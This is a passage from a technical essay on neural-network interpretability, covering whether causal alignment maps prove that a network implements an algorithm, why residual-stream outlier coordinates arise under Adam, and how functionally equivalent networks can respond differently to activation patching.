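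The map performs all of the algorithm's computation, and whoever builds it must already know everything about the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map by training on a limited number of examples, so they tried to train one.

### What trained maps can match

They first used the matching-pairs task, with vectors of four numbers in place of shapes. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer learned it almost perfectly. For each candidate algorithm, they trained alignment maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

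The identity map, which patches selected original units, generally did worst. Orthogonal maps did better, but their IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs and compares them fell substantially in the third layer. With an invertible neural network as the map, IIA for the same algorithm was close to perfect in every layer, so the fall with orthogonal maps is not enough to show where the network keeps its intermediate results.

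The most powerful maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights. The theorem does not apply to these networks because they do not solve the task. The maps probably succeed because a random layer still preserves most of its input. A flexible map can then itself compute whether the first pair matches and select activations that lead to the desired answer.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. The input has three pairs, and the output is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. The first algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns True if either check holds. The second checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, then returns True if both checks hold.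 Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that chosen units in its second layer carried the first algorithm's intermediate results. In that layer, identity and orthogonal maps gave the first algorithm a perfect IIA and the second about 0.75. With invertible networks as maps, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained in the second algorithm instead, the simpler maps gave the first algorithm about 0.65, while the invertible networks gave both a perfect IIA. A high IIA from a powerful map therefore did not show which algorithm the network used.

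The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The four models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Invertible-network maps nonetheless achieved perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, though less well.

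The 410M model began to get the sentences right only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close only once training was complete. The existence of a good map therefore doesn't show whether this model has learned the task. The complexity of the simplest good map seems to fall as the model learns.

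Powerful maps sometimes failed. A third algorithm for the matching task stores the whole first vector as its intermediate variable, and its IIA stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. The invertible network could fit 1,000 training interventions with over 99% accuracy but could not exceed 55% on the full training set, which suggests that it lacked capacity. The first vector is hard to recover because the trained network places inputs with the same intermediate results very close together, and a map must tell them apart. In the network's third layer, the closest such states were about 45 times nearer to each other than the closest states with different results. Training therefore puts some practical limits on what a map can match, although the theorem sets no such limits.

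### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive account, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. If implementation requires only a mapping from physical states to computational ones, a rock warming in the sun can implement a program, because its first state can be labelled as the program's first step, its second state as the second, and so on. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation's state has several components. He argued that a separate part of the system must realise each component, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do.

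Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because its alignments have separate variables that respond correctly to interventions. A follower of Chalmers could object that these variables are coordinates of a recoded layer and not real parts of the system. But trained networks rarely encode one variable per unit, so a ban on recoding would also rule out the rotations that DAS finds. The objection therefore needs a reason to allow some recodings and not others.

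That reason could come from metaphysics, if some variables are more natural than others, or from an independent theory of what internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues use neither. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps and are willing to accept it for any class because, on the account they favour, causal explanation consists in knowing what would happen under various manipulations. A perfect alignment provides that knowledge, and even lets the experimenter change one variable while leaving the others as they were.

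They then argue that a claim of implementation can be true but explain little. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If we say that she checks each pair and compares the results, we expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. The claim is useful because it lets us predict what she will do in cases we haven't tried. An alignment that works only by looking up known inputs doesn't let us make such predictions. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

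Prediction also lets us say that a network made a mistake. Suppose a network follows the sensible algorithm except on one input, where it wrongly treats two different shapes as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake. We can say the network misrepresented the shapes only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm, and unrestricted alignment gives us no reason to prefer it.

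This division of labour is reasonable, but in proposing it Geiger and colleagues concede the relativist's main point, that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They expect the right class of maps to vary with the kind of system and the task. They also rely a little too much on how hard the maps are to find. They report that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only of the algorithm that stores the first vector. Since the misleading alignments were often learnable, the argument has to rest on generalisation.

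### Testing alignments on new inputs

There is some direct evidence that generalisation helps. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model with no names shared between training and testing. On the randomly initialised model, they could no longer find an alignment, even with complex maps, so the earlier apparent success had probably depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still gave perfect IIA and the orthogonal one did reasonably well.

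This test suits the invariant standard well because it uses only outputs. Transporting a finished map to new coordinates cannot change its score, although training a map from scratch in those coordinates might produce a different map.

The difficulty of a test on new inputs, however, depends on how much they differ from the training inputs. In the matching task, the inputs were vectors of random numbers, so practically every test input was new, yet powerful maps still scored over 80% on random networks. The test vectors came from the same range as the training vectors, and a map that had learned to compare training vectors could also compare new ones. New names are a harder test because the map was not trained on the model's encodings of them. But the experiment with names only distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues report no equally demanding test on the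 networks with a built-in algorithm, where the problem was to distinguish the right algorithm from its rival.

### Limiting the maps

The other obvious remedy is to forbid complicated maps. Researchers had a similar argument about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property itself, so its success shows little about what the network represents. Some proposed checking how easily a probe learns arbitrary labels, and others reporting its accuracy and complexity together. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never settled on an answer.

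Restricting the maps to rotations rules out the lookup table in the proof, and it gave the correct results on the networks with built-in algorithms. The Pythia results also support the restriction, since the IIA of orthogonal maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but admit that they cannot formally justify the restriction. Orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may partly learn the task.

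Rotations can also miss variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, storing a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. No rotation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, so rotations are a sensible first choice there, but they may not always be enough.

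Limiting the complexity of the alignment map also means that the verdict is no longer invariant under every reparameterization. Redescribing a layer with a complicated nonlinear $T$ turns an alignment that was a simple rotation into a complicated nonlinear map, although every intervention has the same effect as before. An analyst who accepts only simple maps will therefore accept the alignment in one description and reject it in the other. The limit is still worth having, because without it the test can hardly fail.

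### Deciding in advance what counts as an intervention

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, trace this kind of trouble to how researchers decide which action in the world counts as which intervention in a model, a step they usually leave unstated. They imagine Omar, who has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A ends up fixed at 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well and should try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation. Because she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if it produces the result she predicted, no experiment could count against her theory, and the same rule would protect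 the theory that B causes A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule meeting four requirements, all of which look reasonable, agrees with Sofia's rule for every action that affects the modelled quantities. First, an action that produces exactly the results of an intervention counts as that intervention. Second, an action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results. Third, whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes. Fourth, an action that creates dependencies the model does not allow does not count as an intervention.

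Their models describe probability distributions rather than neural networks, but the map in the triviality proof follows the same rule. In the toy example, the activations (0.5, −0.5) counted as "the base with $Q$ copied from the source" only because they gave the output the algorithm predicted.

Avoiding this problem requires giving up a requirement. One option is to explain each action as an intervention on a single variable wherever possible. Suppose total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds. In the simplified numbers that Jørgensen and colleagues use, raising the first kind by 1 raises a heart disease score by 2, and raising the second kind by 1 lowers it by 1. A model fitted to the total alone predicts a rise of 0.5 in both cases. If raising the first kind counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the experiment refutes the model. Under Sofia's rule, the experimenter must have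 intervened on heart disease too, so the experiment does not refute the model. However, the single-variable rule also rejects a sound model whenever an action really does change two variables at once.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves an intervention, but then someone has to define "simplest". In one example, a figure chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the two outer positions give a reward and the middle one gives a penalty. A model that records only whether the figure goes left or right predicts that going left gives a reward two times in three. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the figure always lands on the middle position and gets the penalty, which refutes the model.

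Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a system has no unique causal representation. They still think experiments can refute a causal model's predictions, as long as the rule for interpreting actions comes from outside the model and is not adjusted to protect the model from refutation. For patching, this would mean choosing the class of maps, the number of coordinates to replace and the kind of new inputs before looking at any IIA results, then fitting rival algorithms under the same conditions.

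## The case for keeping the basis the network privileges

Anyone who has to choose a class of maps before an experiment could base the choice on the network itself. A network stores its weights and activations in particular coordinates. Its nonlinear functions act along some of those coordinates, and the usual training algorithms keep separate statistics for every stored weight. Some researchers therefore think a standard that treats all invertible descriptions as equal discards real information. They would expect such a standard to lead to the theorem that any algorithm fits any network that solves the task.

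### What survives when every coordinate system counts

Suppose an analyst may redescribe every layer with any smooth invertible map. Near any one state, the step from one layer to the next is approximately linear, with a matrix of derivatives $J$. New coordinates on both layers turn $J$ into $BJA^{-1}$, where $A$ and $B$ are invertible and can be chosen to produce any other matrix of the same shape and rank. To first order, then, the rank is the only local fact that all descriptions share. If the step between two layers of 512 units has rank 22, then near that state only 22 combinations of the first layer's activations affect the second. That is useful to know, but we can learn little else from the rank. For example, the toy network's decoder has derivatives (1, 1) before the shear and (1, 0) after it, and other coordinates would give any pair except (0, 0).

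Some facts about the whole map also survive relabelling, as a finite example shows. Take two functions from the numbers 1 to 5 to themselves. The first sends three inputs to one output and two to another, while the second sends four inputs to one output and one to another. Relabelling the inputs and outputs never changes how many inputs share an output, so it can't turn the first function into the second. It can turn the first into any other function that splits its inputs three and two, so only the sizes of these groups (the level sets) survive.

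With continuous activations, a smooth change of coordinates can change the size of a level set, even stretching a short interval into the whole line, but it preserves the level set's topology. For example, if the activations that lead to the output 0 form a circle, no smooth change of coordinates can turn them into a line or two circles. The topology of level sets can also differ between functions whose derivatives have the same rank. The functions $x^2$ and $x^3$ both have a derivative of zero at $x = 0$, but $x^2$ reaches each positive output from two inputs and $x^3$ from only one, so no change of coordinates turns one function into the other.

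Interpretability researchers usually want more than ranks and topology. They look for sparsity, where each quantity in a layer depends on only a few quantities in the layer before, because a sparse mechanism is short enough to understand. But sparsity is uninformative if any invertible change of coordinates is allowed at each layer. If every layer before the output is invertible, each layer's state can be described by the input that produced it. Each layer then just copies the one before, which is about as sparse as a computation can get, and the final step computes the network's entire function. This is possible for any such network, whatever it has learned. Intervention results are invariant under these changes of coordinates, so they do not show which description is sensible.

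To make sparsity informative again, one has to rule out some coordinates. The data could supply a reason, since pixels have neighbours and text comes in separate tokens, and an arbitrary map would scramble both. But the analyst would then be using their own knowledge of the data, when the aim was to find out what the network had learned. A more promising test is sensitivity to the weights. The coordinates that make every layer sparse might change completely after a tiny change in the weights that hardly affects the network's behaviour, and one could reject coordinates that are this fragile. Training might also favour some axes over others, but then a coordinate-free analysis may need to cover the whole training process and not only the finished network.

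### Nonlinearities that act on each neuron

The simplest reason to treat some axes differently comes from the architecture, because the effect of a ReLU layer depends on the axes in which it is applied. The layer applies $\max(0, z)$ to each neuron separately, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$.

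A ReLU layer's own symmetries, which reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors, change the basis much less than a rotation does, and many claims about neurons remain true under them. Examples are "some neuron is active on exactly these inputs" and "this neuron is twice as active on the first input as on the second." Setting the neuron to zero also has the same effect on the output. The number of silent neurons on a given input doesn't change either, so this kind of sparsity is a real property of the layer. Claims about a neuron's index, or about which of two neurons has the larger activation, can become false.

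DAS searches over arbitrary rotations, which are not symmetries of such a layer. A rotated direction can still matter, because the next matrix can use any combination of neurons. The toy decoder, for example, uses the sum of its two units, which lies along neither axis. The axes the network privileges therefore need not be meaningful, and an analyst who keeps the neuron basis still has to find out what the neurons do.

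### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. The architecture alone wouldn't lead us to expect this, because a transformer gives the same outputs after any rotation of the residual stream if the rest of the model is suitably adjusted. If training didn't favor any axes either, a typical feature would be spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each, which is less than 3% for $d = 1{,}280$.

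Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. Over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had at least one outlier.

Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a set of values after standardising them, gives a test for special axes that needs no threshold. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The entries of a vector that points in a random direction in many dimensions look like Gaussian samples, so a residual stream without special axes should score about 3. The model's activations scored far higher, and randomly rotating them brought the score down to almost exactly 3. A high score is therefore evidence of special axes, but a score of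 3 doesn't rule them out, because a model with special axes could also happen to score 3.

Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the axes. They trained a model with a version that does not, and it performed just as well, with outliers that were, if anything, more extreme. The second was limited numerical precision, since keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates might help. But when they rotated all the weights of the trained model, the loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds.

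The last test was to train two models with rotations in place. One had a single random rotation between the stream and all the blocks, and the other had a different rotation at every point where a block reads or writes. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was close to 3. The outliers reappeared in the blocks' coordinates when the rotation was shared, but almost disappeared when the rotations were separate. So a transformer doesn't need special axes in its stream, but they arise when all of its blocks work in the same coordinates.

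This left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the main suspect, though Elhage and colleagues said they had not proved it. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so its steps depend on the axes. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is the same size for both weights, so it moves against (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves against (5, 0), which is (3, 4) in the original axes. Plain gradient descent moves directly against the gradient, so it takes the same path in either set of axes.

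In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a model of this size.

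### The optimizer's share and the architecture's

Changing the optimizer alone did not bring excess kurtosis close to zero in a larger model. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and doesn't rescale its entries separately, lowered the excess kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575 when Adam still trained the embeddings, and to 361 when Muon trained those too. The researchers then gave each normalisation layer one learned scale in place of one per coordinate, and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings. With Muon and both of these changes, the excess kurtosis was 0.04.

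The optimizer's effect in this work has to be separated from the architecture's, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions. A cleaner test keeps Adam and changes only the axes in which it tracks its statistics. OrthoAdam, described in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), does this by applying orthogonal matrices to the gradients. According to *S2D* (2026), rotating Adam's basis in this way removes the outliers without hurting performance. This result supports Elhage and colleagues' suspicion more directly than a switch to Muon does, because Muon also differs from Adam in other ways.

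Architecture affects how large the largest activations are. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time. In the standard design, which normalises the input to each block, the largest activation was 3,818. Normalising each block's output as well cut it to 520, and replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut it to 153. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text. Turning off weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, raised the largest activation to 12,275.

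These results don't conflict with the argument that Adam causes the network to privilege a basis. Normalisation can lead a network to make some vectors very long, but a normalisation that treats all directions alike can't cause that length to be concentrated in a few stored coordinates. A per-coordinate gain can, and so can an optimizer with per-weight statistics.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed the largest coordinates through training. Three runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds had no top-three coordinates in common. In the run they followed closely, the largest coordinates were established by about step 4,000 of 143,000. They also compared weight decay, which shrinks the weights that feed a coordinate, with the gradients that maintain those weights. The raw gradients were about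 a hundred times too weak to sustain the large coordinates, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough. Chance therefore determines which coordinates become large, but it does not explain why only a few do.

Another result from McClendon and colleagues gives the invariantist some support. Normalisation weakens the gradients that flow back through a token with very large activations. When they removed large coordinates one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model, the strength of the gradient tracked the token's overall magnitude and did not depend on which coordinate they removed. They also enlarged some activations by scaling the weights behind them, then resumed training. Training undid 73% of the excess magnitude when they had scaled up only the largest coordinate, and 71% when they had scaled up the top 16 together. At least in this small model, training regulated the overall magnitude,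 which a rotation of the basis leaves unchanged.

Researchers disagree about whether the outliers do anything useful. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, think they do, because a large coordinate lengthens the whole vector, so normalisation shrinks all the others. In their 2-billion-parameter models, capping activations at 1,000 slightly raised the final loss, and capping them at 100 made training fail. Replacing normalisation with the squashing function badly hurt performance, whereas Sun and colleagues found no harm. The learning rate may explain part of this difference, since Qiu and colleagues' standard setting was about 14 times higher, and their squashing model trained only at a much lower one. But they found that a small learned gate after normalisation could do the rescaling instead, which reduced the outliers and slightly improved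 the loss. This suggests that the network needs the rescaling but can get it without extreme coordinates.

### Noise in the weights

Two networks can have identical outputs and still react differently when something disturbs their weights. Take the single unit from the flat-minimum example, without its ReLU, and call its weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Their product should again be 1, so the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equivalent. Now add independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both weights. For an input of 1, the expected squared error is

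$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 0.02 for the first setting and 1.00 for the second. The rescaling made the network about 50 times more fragile without changing its outputs.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, and derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error. They compared hidden layers using the table of dot products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. In most of the solutions, this table can be almost anything. For a task in which the network places items in a hierarchy, they chose optimal weights whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The table then had a lot of structure that did not come from the hierarchy.

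Noise in the weights removes most of this freedom. If $X$ holds the $P$ training inputs, and with convenient scaling of the noise, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + c\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $c$ does not depend on which solution we choose. The first term appears because hidden activations multiply the noise in $W_2$, and the second because $W_2$ multiplies the noise in $W_1$. Among all the optimal networks, those that minimise this sum have the same table of dot products, and the training data determine it. In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy now had similar hidden vectors.

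Other kinds of robustness did not constrain the hidden geometry. Noise in the inputs favours only a small overall map $W_2W_1$, and a network can generalise to new data as well as possible even if its hidden representations are arranged in the shape of an elephant.

In the solutions most robust to weight noise, the task determines the lengths and cosine similarities of hidden vectors, the same quantities that the invariance argument had dismissed. But rotating or reflecting the hidden layer gives an equally robust solution, so the result does not single out individual neurons. It is therefore a better defence of cosine similarity than of the neuron basis.

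Braun and colleagues could not classify all the solutions for nonlinear networks, so they experimented on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits. They altered the networks without changing their outputs by rescaling neurons, adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of each copy. The last two methods change the number of neurons, so claims based on counting neurons do not hold for every equivalent network. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. The networks with duplicated neurons lost less accuracy than the other altered networks because some of the noise averaged out.

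Their theorem shows which solutions survive weight noise best, but it assumes nothing about how training reaches a solution, so it doesn't show that training finds them. They suggest that gradient descent's known preference for small weights could push networks toward these solutions. The networks in their digit experiment started from small weights, so the results fit this suggestion but can't show how common such solutions are in large models.

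### Rounding and further training

Quantization saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, and the error this introduces also depends on the network's coordinates. Suppose we round the vector (70, 4, −4, 4) to 15 evenly spaced values from −70 to 70. The step size is 10, so the three small numbers become 0 and the error has length 6.9. A rotation can turn this vector into (37, 29, 37, 37). The 15 values now span −37 to 37, so the step size falls to 5.3 and the error to 2.6.

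Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, tried this with 100 random rotations of Llama-2 7B. At full precision the rotated models are equivalent. With four-bit weights and activations, the best rotation scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on a set of reasoning tasks. In *OptRot*, Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025) derived a bound that shows where the coordinates come in. For simple rounding to $b$ bits, the error of a layer with an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ is at most

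$$\frac{mn\, w_{\max}^2}{(2^b - 1)^2}\, \lambda_{\max},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how strongly the inputs vary in their dominant direction. A rotation leaves $\lambda_{\max}$ alone but can change $w_{\max}$.

Coordinates matter for quantization, but this doesn't support keeping the ones that training produced, since engineers rotate models to get away from them. Quantization doesn't single out a better set either. Gadhikar and colleagues found that rotations chosen for four-bit weights made results worse when the activations also had only four bits. Park and colleagues' results show how much quantized performance depends on training. After one trillion tokens, their model without outliers averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks at four bits, compared with 26.5 for the model they trained with Adam. In their shorter runs, the two recipes had scored almost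 the same at full precision.

Further training can also make equivalent networks compute different functions. If the linear unit's target changes from 1 to 2, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01) and raises the output to 1.02. The same step moves (10, 0.1) to (10.001, 0.2) and raises the output to 2.0002. Knowing only the function both networks computed before the step isn't enough to predict this difference. A rotation, unlike this rescaling, doesn't affect gradient descent, but it does change Adam's updates.

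### Interventions on weights

The invariantist has a good reply, which is that a network with noisy, rounded or retrained weights is a different network. A claim that adding particular noise to particular weights raises the error by a given amount describes an intervention, and it stays true in new coordinates if we transform the noise along with the weights. In the linear unit, noise of 0.1 on each weight of (10, 0.1) corresponds to noise of 0.01 on the first weight of (1, 1) and 1 on the second, and both give an expected error of 1.00. The same works for training if we convert the learning rates or, with Adam, its per-weight statistics.

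The reply is correct, but accepting it means that "equal noise on every weight" is no longer a neutral instruction, because it means different things in different coordinates. When a chip rounds the weights it stores, or Adam divides each weight's update by statistics it keeps for that weight, the implementation fixes the coordinates, whatever the analyst prefers. Relativists could call this a choice of frame, but someone made that choice when building and training the network, and anyone can look it up.

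An invariantist can safely ignore the stored coordinates when making claims about what a fixed network computes, but a description without them is incomplete for predicting the effects of compression or fine-tuning. People still disagree about whether the stored coordinates also help to explain the computation itself. One could test this by training pairs of models to the same loss, one with ordinary Adam and one with Adam's statistics in rotated axes, and then running two searches for causal variables on each model with the same budget. One search would stay close to the stored axes and the other would start from random ones. If the first search found variables that better predicted patching results on new inputs, and did so only in the models trained with ordinary Adam, the stored axes would help to explain how those models work. If the two searches did equally well, the outlier coordinates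 would matter for engineering but would do little to explain the model's answers. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with the outlier coordinates, but they give no figures.

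## Whether networks with the same outputs must respond alike to interventions

It is easy to shorten the argument for interventions too far. An intervention result is an output, so it may seem that any change that preserves a network's outputs must also preserve its intervention results. This is true of reparameterizations, because the old and new decoders match on every state, including states that no input produces. Functional equivalence requires only that

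$$f_2(f_1(x)) = f_2'(f_1'(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and a patch usually gives the decoder something other than $f_1(x)$. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, functional equivalence can even hold between networks with different architectures, whose layers need not have the same number of units.

### Two ways to compute XOR

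The XOR (exclusive or) of two binary inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two networks can compute it differently. A "copy network" stores $(a, b)$, and its decoder computes the XOR of the stored values. A "tally network" stores $(a \text{ OR } b,\ a \text{ AND } b)$, and its decoder subtracts the second value from the first.

| Input | State of the copy network | State of the tally network | Output of both |
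|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input be (1, 0). In the copy network, patching the first variable gives the state (1, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 0. In the tally network, both inputs produce the state (1, 0), so patching changes nothing and the output stays at 1. This is true for any alignment map, because every map gives equal states equal values.

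The two networks are functionally equivalent, but neither is a reparameterization of the other. $T$ would have to send the copy network's states (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same state, and no invertible map does that. Functional equivalence guarantees matching results only when the experimenter replaces the whole layer, and we learn nothing from that intervention.

The example also shows a weakness of model stitching, in which researchers train a map from one network's layer to another's and check whether the second network can finish the computation. Stitching works in both directions here. We can compute the OR and the AND from $(a, b)$, and we can map the tally network's (1, 0) to the copy network's (0, 1) and leave the other states alone. Every output is correct, although the networks respond differently to patches. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, objects more generally that a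 stitching map needs to produce only a small set of states that suffice for the right behaviour. Grant's alternative rotates each network's activations, copies only some of the rotated coordinates from one network into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a shared variable would predict. This would expose the difference between the XOR networks, because no part of the tally network's state could give the copy network the information about which of the two inputs was 1.

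### When the function determines the network

For some networks, the function nearly determines the weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two sets of ReLU weights that produce the same function on a suitable set of inputs can differ only by reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Both changes are reparameterizations, so any intervention transported from one network to the other gives the same result in both.

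These conditions do not always hold. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some ReLU networks have further parameter changes that preserve their function, and that these networks form a set of positive measure, so they are not isolated exceptions. The XOR networks also agree on only four inputs, which are far too few to determine the weights. Similarly, when researchers call two language models equivalent on a task, they have compared them only on a limited set of prompts.

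### When no two inputs share a state

The tally network differs from the copy network because it merges two inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models almost never do this, whether their weights are random or trained. The proof uses the squared distance between the model's final states at the last token for two different prompts, as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some setting of the weights separates the two prompts, so randomly drawn weights separate them with probability 1. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume in weight space into the measure-zero set where the prompts merge, so training preserves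 the property.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. Quantization can cause collisions, and so can giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

If two networks' layers are both injective, pairing the states that each input produces in the two networks gives a bijection between the states they reach on real inputs. This is much weaker than a reparameterization. The bijection exists even if the two networks give different answers to every input, so it is not evidence of a shared mechanism. It can be highly nonlinear, because neighbouring states in one network need not be neighbours in the other. It is also not defined on the unreached states that a patch can create.

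Two networks can have identical states on every input and still respond differently to a patch. Suppose both store the input $(a, b)$ as $(a, a, b)$. One decoder computes the XOR of the first and third values. The other does the same when the two copies of $a$ agree, but outputs 0 when they differ. The copies agree on every real input, so the networks give the same outputs. Patching only the first unit from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 0) produces the state (1, 0, 0), for which the first decoder outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

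If each unit can only be on or off, no relabelling of the states turns one of these decoders into the other, because the first outputs 1 for four of the eight states and the second for only two. With real-valued activations, if only the network's final answer counts as its output, we can usually extend the pairing to unreached states so that the answers match everywhere. The same kind of construction lets any algorithm fit any network that solves the task. So in injective networks, functional equivalence and reparameterization remain clearly different only if we limit $T$, for example to linear maps.

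### Trained networks that give the same answers

Ordinary training can also produce networks that give the same answers but respond differently to patching, as the contrived XOR networks do. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a sequence one symbol at a time and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For every subset of a network's six hidden units, they computed how often patching in those units' values from another sequence made the output follow that other sequence. The smallest subset that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four in one.

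They found similar differences among language models. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate at indirect object identification. By the same 90% standard, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, and the other five each needed two.

The number of hidden units depends on the stored coordinates, since a rotation could spread one unit's content over several. The number of heads is more robust, because the known weight symmetries reorder heads or change coordinates inside them. Both counts also depend on the threshold. When it was raised from 90% to 95%, the five reseeded models no longer all needed the same number of heads, and one model's count went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. A difference of one head may therefore come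 from a small difference in success rates. Still, nobody could have worked out these success rates from the models' accuracy.

He and colleagues also prove when testing outputs alone can't settle a claim about mechanism. Let $D^*$ be the information per trial that separates a network from the nearest network for which the claim is false. Any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and that confirms a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

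$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If a network with the same input–output behaviour makes the claim false, then $D^* = 0$ for any experiment that only sets inputs and reads outputs, and no number of trials is enough. Their example pairs a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feed-forward chain that has exactly the same outputs at a chosen delay. Recording a single internal unit was enough to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Internal recordings can therefore separate some networks without any patching.

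### One network, several algorithms

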